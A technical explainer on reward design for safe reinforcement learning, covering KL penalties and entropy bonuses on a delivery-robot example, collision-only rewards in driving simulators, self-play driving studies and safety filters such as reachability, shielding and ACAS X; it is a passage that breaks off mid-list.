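Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy waits with probability 0.2, circles with probability 0.1, takes the detour with probability 0.3 and goes direct with probability 0.4. The safe plans have a return of 0, so their factor is exp(0) = 1. The direct route's factor is exp(−0.01/β). After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the result is:

| Policy | Wait | Circle | Detour | Direct | Parcels delivered |
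|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| β = 0.1 | 21% | 10% | 31% | 38% | 69% |
| β = 0.01 | 27% | 13% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| β = 0.001 | 33% | 17% | 50% | 0.003% | 50% |

With β = 0.1, training barely changes the robot's behaviour. The robot collides about 3.8 times per thousand trips, compared with 4 for the reference policy. With β = 0.001, it almost never collides, but it delivers only half the parcels because it no longer takes the direct route and still waits and circles as the reference policy did.

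The three safe plans keep their 2:1:3 odds in every row. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for any two options with equal rewards. The robot therefore inherits from the reference policy any behaviour that the reward does not optimise. If the reference policy had taken the detour with probability 0.57, waited with probability 0.02 and circled with probability 0.01, the same training with β = 0.001 would have produced a robot that delivered 95% of its parcels.

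Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when the reward takes only two values and β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its acceptable options. The relative odds of those options stay the same. Of all the policies that choose only acceptable options, this one is closest to the reference. The KL penalty therefore determines which of these policies is best, even when β is too small to affect the trade-off with safety.

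The size of the collision penalty now matters, although it made no difference under a collision-only reward. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as keeping the penalty at 1 and lowering β to 0.001. The right β also depends on the reference policy. Limiting use of the direct route to 1% requires a β of about 0.0024 with the reference above, but about 0.0015 if the reference takes that route 90% of the time. Dymetman recommends choosing the share of acceptable outcomes first and calculating β from it.

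A strong penalty preserves good habits, but how much it hurts performance varies by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On a task called PantryPlan, β = 0.3 kept the variety of correct solutions near its initial level, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same β cut the success rate to 20.7%. A method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions reached 81.6% on the mathematical task, but with less variety.

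A reference policy can also rule out behaviour the designer wants. If it gives the detour a probability of zero, the formula keeps it at zero for every β. A similar problem arises when the reference policy's actions vary too little, even if none has a probability of zero. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) used a reference whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance, then reduced the variation around those actions. As the variation approached zero, the penalty and the gradients exploded and training became unstable.

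### Spreading the choice with an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for being unpredictable, usually to keep it exploring. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an identity that connects it to the KL penalty:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

where H is the entropy. If the reference policy chooses evenly among all the options, the last term is a constant. An entropy bonus is then equivalent to a penalty for departing from a completely even choice.

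For the delivery robot, an entropy bonus with weight 0.001 gives waiting, circling and the detour a probability of a third each and the direct route about 0.0015%, so the robot delivers a third of its parcels. With a weight of 0.1, each safe plan has a probability of about 26% and the direct route 23%. The bonus removes the inherited preference for the detour seen with the reference policy in the table and makes the safe plans equally likely.

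The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. If there were ten empty areas to drive round and the designer counted each as a separate plan, there would be twelve safe plans and the robot would deliver one parcel in twelve. A robot that chooses step by step and counts the bonus as part of its return tends to favour places with many safe moves, such as an open yard rather than a doorway.

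In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) object that an entropy bonus leaves some probability on every action, including very bad ones, and can rank a varied policy above one that earns more reward. They instead train on a range of possible reward functions and credit the best of several attempts under each.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by how often the policy produces it, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. This would suit a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules, but it would work badly for the delivery robot. With a reward of 1 for each safe plan and 0.99 for the direct route, the robot would choose all four about equally often.

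### What the network finds easy

A network uses many of the same weights for different options, so making one option more likely also changes the others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows how this can block learning even when no rewards are tied. It considers a best, a mediocre and a bad output, each of which the network represents by a list of features. If the features of the best and mediocre outputs point in opposing directions, then for some initial policies the expected reward never rises above the mediocre output's reward. Other weights would make the best output almost certain, but gradient ascent from those starting points never reaches them.

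Dymetman gives a small example. A policy generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and receives a reward of 1 if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences tie for this reward. But the policy chooses the third symbol based only on the second, without access to the first. The easiest way for it to make the first and last symbols match is to repeat the same symbol throughout.

Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 with a KL penalty of β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone with β = 0.1. The restricted reference policy, which is the ideal limit in theory, would have put about 49% on the other six acceptable sequences.

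Dymetman also trained a policy that could see both earlier symbols and so could represent this ideal solution. It still collapsed when β was small from the start. Starting with a moderate β and then reducing it largely avoided the collapse, so the order of training also affects which solution the policy reaches. The example is far simpler than driving, but it suggests that a network might settle on waiting partly because standing still requires the same output in every situation, while the detour requires the right turn at each corner.

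## What have experiments with driving policies and robots found?

In the CARLA simulator, cars trained on a collision penalty alone barely moved. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own reward with fourteen baselines in a small simulated town. Two baselines used the same collision-only reward as the delivery example. One trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes an entropy bonus, and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small. Each car trained for one million steps, and the results are averaged over three random seeds.

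The two collision-only cars averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h and covered 4.7 and 14.8 metres per episode. Their route completion was 0.01, and their success rate (the share of episodes in which the car reaches its goal without a collision) was zero. With DriveMind's full reward, the car averaged 19.4 km/h, covered 2,083 metres and had a success rate of 0.97.

A DriveMind episode ends if the car crashes, strays more than 3 metres from its lane, or stays below 1 km/h for 90 seconds. Under a collision-only reward, the last rule doesn't deter standing still, because a stuck car still finishes with a return of 0, the highest possible.

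### A good collision record at 0.01 km/h

*VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) had already reported on the same two baselines. At the end of training, its collision-only SAC car averaged 0.01 km/h, moved 21 centimetres per episode and collided in 1.3% of episodes. A car trained on the paper's proposed reward averaged 17.4 km/h, drove 1,780 metres and collided in 68% of episodes.

By that count the stationary car is about fifty times safer, but it does worse per kilometre. The paper gives 14,009 collisions per kilometre for the stationary car and 2.5 for the other. The first number means little because the car hardly covered any distance. A cruder calculation, dividing the share of episodes with a collision by the average distance, gives the same order, with about 62 per kilometre for the stationary car and 0.4 for the other.

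Huang and colleagues blame the sparse reward, which gives the car too little information to discover productive driving. They call standing still a "local optimum", a solution that beats similar ones but is not the best overall. This explanation understates the problem with the reward, because a car that explored more and learned to drive perfectly would have received almost no more reward than one that stood still.

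The town had kerbs and 20 other vehicles, so standing still would have been safer for an unskilled driver, and this was not an exact tie like the one in the delivery example. SAC's entropy bonus may have contributed. DriveMind controls both pedals with one number, positive for the throttle and negative for the brake, so a car that varies this number evenly around zero brakes half the time.

Both teams were proposing rival rewards and ran the baselines themselves, using a collision-only rule that Cao and colleagues had published in 2022. They may have tuned the baselines poorly, but that matters less for this one than for most, because tuning can't make a collision-only reward favour driving. The papers also aren't independent. The test results that Huang and colleagues quote in their text match DriveMind's exactly, including the 4.7 and 14.8 metres, so both papers probably report the same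 runs.

### Adding a reward for motion

DriveMind's full reward differs from a collision penalty in many ways, but in two other comparisons from the same experiments, only one part of the reward differs.

The first comparison starts from LORD, a method in which a model that matches images to text penalises the car when its surroundings resemble a description of something bad, such as a collision. LORD's reward is close to safety-only, and the car trained with it drove very slowly. Huang and colleagues then added a reward for speed. In the second comparison, Wasif and colleagues removed the part of DriveMind's reward that covers speed, lane position, heading and stability.

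| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Route completion | Success rate | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.9 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 2.80 |
| DriveMind without its speed and lane part | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 |
| DriveMind in full | 19.4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

With the speed reward, LORD's car drove about 165 times as far, but the share of training episodes with a collision rose from 9.5% to 92%. Wasif and colleagues call the part they removed a "critical safety veto" because it multiplies its four factors together and gives no reward if any of them is zero. But removing it mainly took away the car's ability to drive.

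Rewarding progress doesn't guarantee that a car will move. One baseline, ASAP-RL, rewards forward progress, overtaking and reaching the destination, and penalises collisions. Its car averaged 1.25 km/h and never succeeded. Wasif and colleagues describe it as driving "aggressively yet unsafely", which is hard to reconcile with that speed. The original ASAP-RL also relied on demonstrations and ready-made manoeuvres, and the re-implementation may have kept only its reward. A stationary car is therefore a reason to inspect the reward, but doesn't prove that a term is missing.

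### Robots that could not stand still

Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023), in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated wheeled robot that could not stop and wait. It could drive at 0.2 or 0.4 metres per second, either straight ahead or turning in either direction at one of two rates. It trained in a five-metre arena full of obstacles, in episodes of up to 400 steps.

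Some of the robots received a survival bonus of 0.1 for each step and a penalty of 10 for a collision. Others had the same penalty, but at each step they earned their forward speed minus their turning speed. The evaluation started the robots close to obstacles and lasted 100 steps. Two versions of each robot differed in the size of the camera image:

| Step reward | Image | Episodes with a collision, training arena | Episodes with a collision, circuit |
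|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | Small | 43.2% | 72.5% |
| Survival bonus | Large | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Speed minus turning | Small | 74.8% | 82.3% |
| Speed minus turning | Large | 70.5% | 58.3% |

The robots with the survival bonus chose each action about equally often, apart from a slight preference for one side. This is expected if the reward leaves speed and direction undecided when no obstacle is near. The robots with the speed reward mostly drove at full speed and avoided turning, which made obstacles harder to dodge.

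Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues knew that a robot might learn to avoid collisions by driving in circles, the second plan in the delivery example, so they added the circuit, a track too narrow for circling. All the robots had trouble with its sharp turns, and image size mattered more there than the reward did. They didn't repeat the training runs with different seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

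In a second task, the robot had to reach a goal. Both versions of the reward gave 10 for arrival and −10 for a collision. One added an amount at each step for moving towards the goal, and the other added the same amount minus the robot's top speed, so that the result was never positive. In the training arena, the robot trained with the subtraction reached the goal in 96.9% of episodes and took 79 steps on average, compared with 67.9% and 173 steps for the robot trained without it.

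The difference comes from how each reward scores a slow approach. Suppose a straight path takes 40 steps at full speed or 80 at half speed. Under the first reward, the fast robot earns 40 × 0.4 = 16 on the way and the slow one earns 80 × 0.2 = 16, so speed makes no difference before discounting. Under the second, the fast robot loses nothing and the slow one loses 80 × 0.2 = 16. Discounting at 0.99 per step gives the fast robot an advantage under either reward, but the advantage is about three times as large under the second. The robot trained with the first reward did favour the lower speed.

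With new starting points and goals, the two robots' success rates fell to 35.5% and 22.6%. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues turned off collision detection for these tests, so the results don't show whether the faster robot was also more dangerous.

### Arriving, but not comfortably

Rewarding a policy for reaching its destination keeps it from avoiding collisions by staying parked, but qualities the reward leaves out can still vary. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, studied a policy trained with this kind of reward as part of BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests. They trained it by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars in a scene, for 100 billion steps, counted per car.

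Their simple reward has three terms. A car earns 1 for getting within 2 metres of its goal, loses 0.5 for leaving the road, and loses 0.5 plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second for colliding. It earns nothing for a smooth ride or for staying in its lane.

They compared this policy with PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 candidate trajectories at each step and picks one by scoring traffic rules, progress and comfort. The test was Val14, a standard set of 1,118 mostly routine scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. Higher scores are better:

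| nuPlan Val14 score | Self-play policy, simple reward | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Making progress | 99.11 | 99.11 |
| Progress along the route | 92.26 | 90.26 |
| Avoiding collisions | 91.46 | 97.90 |
| Time to collision | 62.52 | 93.83 |
| Driving in the right direction | 92.13 | 99.96 |
| Comfort | 39.18 | 94.72 |
| Overall | 67.24 | 92.13 |

The learned policy made as much progress as PDM but fell furthest behind it on comfort. The next largest gap was in time to collision, which measures how close the car comes to hitting something. The simple reward doesn't penalise near misses. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios, the policy scored slightly higher than PDM overall, 42.10 to 41.68, even though it scored 11.25 on comfort and PDM scored 93.75.

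BehaviorBench's own scenarios show a similar trade-off. In 1,000 busy scenes taken from real traffic recordings, driving among rule-based cars, the learned policy reached its goal 80.2% of the time and PDM only 24.8%. PDM often gets stuck because it can't change lanes. But the learned policy scored only 27.9 for comfort, against PDM's 90.6. The comfort score falls each time the car exceeds a limit on forward or backward acceleration, sideways acceleration, or jerk, checked every tenth of a second. A score of 27.9 means the car was breaking more than two of these three limits at once, on average.

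### How much of the discomfort comes from the reward?

The comparison with PDM can't isolate the effect of the reward because the two planners also differ in other ways. PDM selects its trajectories partly for comfort and follows the centre of its lane by design. The learned policy has to choose among seven fixed levels of acceleration. If these are the simulator's default levels, which are about 1.33 metres per second squared apart, moving from one level to the next within a tenth of a second produces a jerk of about 13 metres per second cubed, above the comfort limit of 5. Some of the rough ride may therefore come from the fixed acceleration levels.

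A second network, which Distelzweig and colleagues trained on a richer reward, gives better evidence about the reward. It took the weights of the reward's terms as inputs, so they could choose a driving style after training. An "aggressive" setting with no comfort penalty drove noticeably less comfortably than the "normal" and "cautious" settings, which had one. All three used the same network and the same seven levels of acceleration, so smoother driving was possible with those controls. But the settings also differed in speed and in several other weights, so the difference in comfort may not be due to the penalty alone.

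A hybrid planner's results also suggest that the simple reward left good options unused. The hybrid lets PDM drive until all 15 of PDM's candidates score zero. It then simulates the learned policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best by a score that includes comfort and lane position. Among rule-based traffic in the busy scenes, the hybrid raised comfort from the learned policy's 27.9 to 45.9 and cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but it reached fewer goals, 66.7% instead of 80.2%. Part of the gain in comfort comes from the time PDM spends driving. But the overall score also rose sharply when the hybrid simulated the policy's actions for just a tenth of a second instead of not at all. This suggests that the policy's most likely actions often included a better one that the simple reward hadn't trained it to prefer.

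### Fewer collisions only in familiar traffic

The collision term was present in the simple reward, and the policy learned it well for the traffic it trained with. Other traffic gave different results. The table shows how often each planner caused a collision and reached its goal in the busy scenes:

| Surrounding traffic | Learned policy: collisions | Learned policy: goals | PDM: collisions | PDM: goals |
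|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the learned policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Aggressive style | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.6% | 35.2% |
| Normal style | 3.4% | 88.8% | 0.7% | 30.4% |
| Rule-based cars | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.3% |
| Cautious style | 5.9% | 76.0% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Replay of recorded cars | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

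The learned policy collided eight times as often among rule-based cars as among copies of itself. The 21.2% figure is an extreme case, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths and never brake for anyone. PDM's collision rate also rose among replayed cars, but only to 3.1%. Aggressive traffic was the exception, perhaps because the aggressive cars' reward had no comfort penalty and put little weight on lane-keeping, like the simple reward the policy had trained on.

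Distelzweig and colleagues then tested whether a better reward would help. They trained a policy on a complex reward with fixed weights, which adds comfort, lane-keeping and other terms and raises the base collision penalty from 0.5 to 3. They checked both policies at intervals during training. The policy trained on the simple reward continued to collide about ten times as often among rule-based cars as among copies of itself, with no steady improvement. The gap was wider with the complex reward.

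This experiment compares rewards but measures only collisions, so it can't show how much the extra terms improve comfort. It suggests that rough rides and collisions with unfamiliar drivers have different causes. The simple reward has no term for a smooth ride, so adding one addresses that omission directly. The reward already penalised collisions with unfamiliar drivers, but the policy had never encountered such drivers in training. Like the linear controllers of Razin and colleagues, it responded well in situations it had encountered, but its responses elsewhere were uncertain.

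### Caution and the size of the penalty

The cautious driving style collided slightly more often than the normal one when surrounded by rule-based cars. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke dangerous situations. Cautious cars also made it harder for others to reach their goals. The planner PDM reached its goal in 17.2% of scenes among cautious cars, compared with 30.4% among normal ones.

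However, the cautious and normal styles have the same collision penalty, 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed, so the cautious car isn't more averse to collisions. It differs in having to slow to below 5 metres per second for its arrival to count, while the normal car's limit is 20. It also has stronger lane-keeping terms and twice the comfort penalty.

The comfort penalty could also explain the extra collisions. The cautious car loses 0.1 of reward for every tenth of a second it brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared, or 1 for a full second, and the normal car loses half as much. Either car loses 4 for a collision at 10 metres per second. Leaving aside the lost reward for arrival, a second of hard braking raises the cautious car's expected reward only if it lowers the chance of such a collision by more than 25 percentage points. For the normal car, the threshold is 12.5 points. The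 experiment can't separate this effect from hesitation because it changed both at once.

In a second self-play study, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each simulated driver its own random penalty weights between 0 and 1. Drivers with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often, but the frequency levelled off above a weight of 0.25.

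A driver's risk of collision also depended on the other driver's collision weight. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a weight that low, and the other driver's weight made little difference, so a high collision weight can't fully protect a driver from others with a low one.

### Driving habits without a reward term

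Sisask and colleagues also examined which traffic rules their policy had learned. Their reward covers much more than safety, with terms for waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, red lights, comfort, lane position, direction and keeping moving. But it has no term for choosing the correct lane before a turn, giving way at a junction or letting pedestrians cross, so the policy could learn these habits only as by-products of the other terms.

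The policy did learn to turn from the correct lane. It started in the wrong lane in 128 test scenarios and made the turn from that lane in only one. For right turns it usually changed lanes almost immediately, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. Turning across another lane risks a collision, so the existing reward terms probably encouraged the policy to use the correct lane but didn't determine when to move into it.

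Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the cars followed the priority rule only some of the time. The car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line that marks where the side-road car must yield changed the outcome in just one scenario.

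A collision penalty requires one of the two cars to yield but doesn't specify which. When the same policy drives both cars, any shared rule for who yields will prevent collisions, even one that contradicts the traffic code. A rule that contradicts the code becomes dangerous when the other driver is a person who expects to have priority.

Stop signs in CARLA gave a similar result. Sisask and colleagues had chosen not to reward stopping at them, because Tartu has far more yield signs and their map doesn't distinguish the two. They reviewed 117 violations:

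- In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to.
- In 24%, the car did yield to another vehicle, but stopped before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

When the policy broke the rule, it usually still achieved the rule's purpose, but in about one violation in seven it did not.

Pedestrians fared less well. When someone was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85%. This definition is generous, because a driver who aims for the gap behind a pedestrian may frighten them without hitting them.

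The reward did include a penalty for crossing the line at a red light, but it didn't cover all the behaviour its designer had in mind. Of 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, about 84% happened as the lights changed, when the car had already crossed the line, which the training simulator permitted but CARLA did not. In the rest, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane, where the penalty didn't apply.

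Avoiding collisions could also bring traffic to a halt. When the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both cars braked in time and then neither moved. The policy got blocked in this way, or by stopping halfway through a tight turn, in 17% of the CARLA scenarios.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, and the one that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29 out of 100 overall on CARLA's standard test routes. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system they were trying to reproduce, scored 93. The two systems collided with vehicles and pedestrians at broadly similar rates, and most of the difference in score came from red lights, stop signs and staying on the route. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow's rules and rewards for traffic lights were very similar to theirs, yet it hardly ever ran a red light. Gigaflow used a network about ten times as large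 and trained on CARLA-style maps, and either difference could explain why it followed traffic laws much more closely with a similar reward.

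## When is a reward for safety alone enough?

The CARLA cars trained only on a collision penalty had to handle both driving and safety, but their reward covered only safety. A designer can instead split the work between a task controller, which drives toward the destination, and a safety filter, which overrides the controller when a collision threatens. This is the strongest case for a safety-only reward, because the filter trained on it doesn't have to make progress toward the destination.

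Suppose the delivery robot's task controller always takes the direct route, which would cause a collision in 1% of trips. A perfect filter prevents each collision and adds five steps to those trips. The robot then never collides, delivers every parcel and takes 10.05 steps on average, which is better than any of the four plans on its own.

The division of labour also makes it less important that a collision-only reward doesn't choose among equally safe policies. The reward does determine how safe the robot could be from any given position, and a filter relies mainly on that number. The filter needs an avoidance action only when a collision is imminent. In an empty yard the task controller is driving, so it doesn't matter whether the avoidance policy would wait or circle there.

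### How a filter decides to intervene

Many times a second, the filter estimates how close the robot would come to any obstacle if it began avoiding a collision now. If this distance exceeds a chosen margin, the filter passes the task controller's command through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the avoidance action. A value function gives the estimate for each situation. It is like the value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it takes the minimum of a series of distances instead of adding up rewards.

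Suppose the delivery robot is heading straight for a pallet at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and its only avoidance action is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, so the value is the present distance minus 1 metre. With a margin of 0.5 metres and a check every tenth of a second, the approach goes as follows:

| Distance to the pallet | Value | Which component acts |
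|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | Task controller |
| 1.8 m | 0.8 m | Task controller |
| 1.6 m | 0.6 m | Task controller |
| 1.4 m | 0.4 m | Filter, which brakes |

The robot stops 0.4 metres from the pallet. It covers 0.2 metres between checks, so even with the worst timing it would stop 0.3 metres away. A larger margin would allow for errors in the distance sensor or the brakes, but the filter would intervene more often.

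### Reachability and shielding

Other road users make the value harder to compute, because the smallest future distance also depends on what they do. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the value for the worst case. If ℓ(x) is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle in situation x, the value is the smallest future ℓ when the robot acts to keep that minimum as large as possible and the others act to make it as small as possible. Where the value is negative, the others can force a collision. Everywhere else the robot has a safe response, so the filter can let the task controller act freely until the value gets close to zero. Control theorists call such a filter "least restrictive".

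If nothing else moves and time advances in steps, the value obeys a simple recursion:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions u of V(next situation after u) }

The smallest distance from now on is the lesser of the present distance and the smallest distance still to come. Exact methods solve an equation of this kind on a grid of situations. With 100 grid points for each quantity, three quantities need a million points and six need a trillion, so engineers use exact solutions only for small problems. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, added a discount factor to the equation so that standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate the value with a neural network. The network can handle larger problems, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

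A filter can also limit how fast the value falls, which avoids an abrupt switch at the margin. A control barrier function h is positive in safe situations, and the filter requires its rate of change to be at least −αh for some positive constant α. With α = 1 per second, a robot's h may fall by up to 1 metre per second when h is 1 metre, but by only 0.2 metres per second when h is 0.2 metres. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, put a filter of this kind over a motorway planner trained by reinforcement learning. The filter also enforces traffic rules and can relax its conditions in a way designed to restore safety as soon as possible.

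Shielding applies the same idea to discrete actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) use a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings to compute which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The shield either removes those actions before the agent chooses or replaces one of them if the agent chooses it.

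A shield can even make the collision penalty redundant. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained a driving agent with a reward of −1 for a collision and 1 for reaching the goal, but used a shield to restrict it to actions that met a safety specification. According to the paper, this agent never receives the penalty and learns only to reach its goal faster. Because the shield handles safety, the reward only has to specify the task.

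### Where the collision-only baseline came from

Huang and colleagues attribute the collision-only reward used for the cars in the previous section to Cao and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Trustworthy safety improvement for autonomous driving using reinforcement learning*. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses the baseline again and describes it as "minimal reward informativeness".

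All of these papers label the baseline TIRL. Wasif and colleagues expand this as "Trajectory-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which would mean inferring a reward from examples of driving. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) expands it as "Trustworthy Improvement Reinforcement Learning" and describes a framework that combines reinforcement learning with rule-based driving. The second expansion fits the title of the 2022 paper. So the framework was apparently meant to improve on an existing driving policy, and the later comparisons trained a car on its reward alone. Those comparisons are a fair test of the reward by itself, but they aren't evidence against the full framework.

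Related work by the same researchers takes the same approach. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the learned policy takes over from a rule-based one only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report that such a system matched or beat the default driving policy at every stage of training. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

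One of these systems reverses the roles: the learned policy pursues the task and the rule-based planner provides safety. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic without traffic lights. Their reward has terms for collisions, getting stuck and completion, but they set the first two to zero and the last to 1. Ten networks estimate the value of each action. The car follows the learned policy only if the average estimate favours it over the planner, enough networks agree, and training has covered the situation often enough. Otherwise the planner drives, and it brakes if all its candidate paths lead to a collision.

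The success rate over 1,000 attempts rose from 67.2% early in training to 94.8%. The learned policy on its own didn't overtake the planner until about 120,000 steps. But an attempt fails if the car either crashes or stands still for five seconds, and the reward is the same for both failures. Ignoring discounting, a learned action with a 5% chance of a crash would therefore have a higher value than a planner action with a 10% chance of getting stuck. A rule-based fallback protects the car from a poorly trained policy, but it can't correct a well-trained policy's preferences.

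### A safeguard trained on collisions alone

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) give the clearest example of a safety-only reward for a filter in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane motorway under an ordinary driving policy. The safeguard's reward is 5 for each 0.75-second step without a collision and 0 after a collision. They state that a policy's score depends only on collisions, and that the driving policy can serve the car's other aims.

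The safeguard uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the present situation and averages the results. It looks 12 steps (9 seconds) ahead and runs 1,200 simulations for each decision. It first simulates what would happen if the driving policy carried on, and explores alternatives such as braking or changing lane if that looks risky. The safeguard takes over when

(value of the best alternative) − (value of carrying on) > 1

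With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, 12 safe steps are worth about 46 points. If the alternative is safe, a gap of 1 point corresponds to a 2.2% chance of an immediate crash. A crash after six safe steps loses about 19.5 points, so the same gap corresponds to a 5.1% chance of that crash. Discounting makes the safeguard more tolerant of distant dangers, which is reasonable for a filter that will check again in 0.75 seconds.

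Cao and colleagues compared it with two rule-based safeguards. One was responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a rule from Intel and Mobileye under which the car brakes whenever it is too close to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The other, based on reachable sets, could also change lane if this was safe under worst-case assumptions. Each row covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, in traffic that the researchers made unusually aggressive:

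| Driving policy | Safeguard | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km | Hard brakes | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | RSS, braking only | 61 | 92.6 | 666 | 56.2 |
| Car-following | Learned, braking only | 54 | 58.3 | 420 | 59.3 |
| Car-following | Reachable set | 66 | 96.3 | 687 | 56.2 |
| Car-following | Learned | 43 | 51.0 | 28 | 59.3 |
| Human-like | Reachable set | 106 | 167.7 | 1,227 | 57.5 |
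| Human-like | Learned | 78 | 80.5 | 416 | 60.6 |

The reward doesn't include speed, yet the cars with the learned safeguard were about 5% faster. The safeguard left the driving policy, whose job was to make progress, in control more of the time. The division of labour worked as intended, although the difference of seven collisions in the first pair could easily be due to chance.

Some of the restraint comes from the rules for when the safeguard may act, rather than from the reward, which covers only safety. Cao and colleagues allow it to act only when the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the RSS distance, so it was likely to intervene less often than RSS whatever it had learned. The threshold of 1 also limits interventions, because it works like a one-point penalty for taking over. With a threshold of zero, the safeguard would intervene for any estimated gain in safety, including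 gains that were only errors in the simulations.

The reward also leaves open how the safeguard avoids a collision. With car-following and lane changes available, the learned safeguard braked hard 28 times and started about 340 lane changes, while the reachable-set version braked hard 687 times and started about six lane changes. A swerve may be much more alarming to passengers than an equally safe stop, so the tie from the delivery example still matters, but only for a few seconds of an emergency rather than the whole journey.

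### Putting a price on needless intervention

The aircraft system ACAS X includes interference among the outcomes it penalizes. Its predecessor, TCAS, warns airline pilots of approaching aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. The pilots and air traffic controllers handle the rest of the flight, so the division of labour is almost ideal. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design of ACAS X. A computer calculates in advance the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation and stores the results in a table for use in flight.

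The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system also receives smaller penalties for alerting the pilots at all and for changing an instruction it has already given. Needless alerts disrupt traffic, and pilots who get too many of them may stop responding.

The small penalties are necessary even when safety is the main goal. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. An alert is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. If alerts carried no penalty, the system would issue one to lower that chance by one in a million. When no other aircraft was near, alerting and staying silent would score the same, and the system might tell the pilots to climb for no reason.

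Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, faced the same problem with a small two-wheeled robot in an office. A person or another program drives the robot, and SAFER corrects the commands in three stages:

- If the robot's present course leads to a collision within roughly its stopping distance, it brakes as hard as it can.
- If the course is clear that far but not twice as far, a learned policy proposes a correction. A search then tries 25 trajectories close to that proposal and picks the one with the lowest cost.
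- If neither applies, the operator's command goes through.

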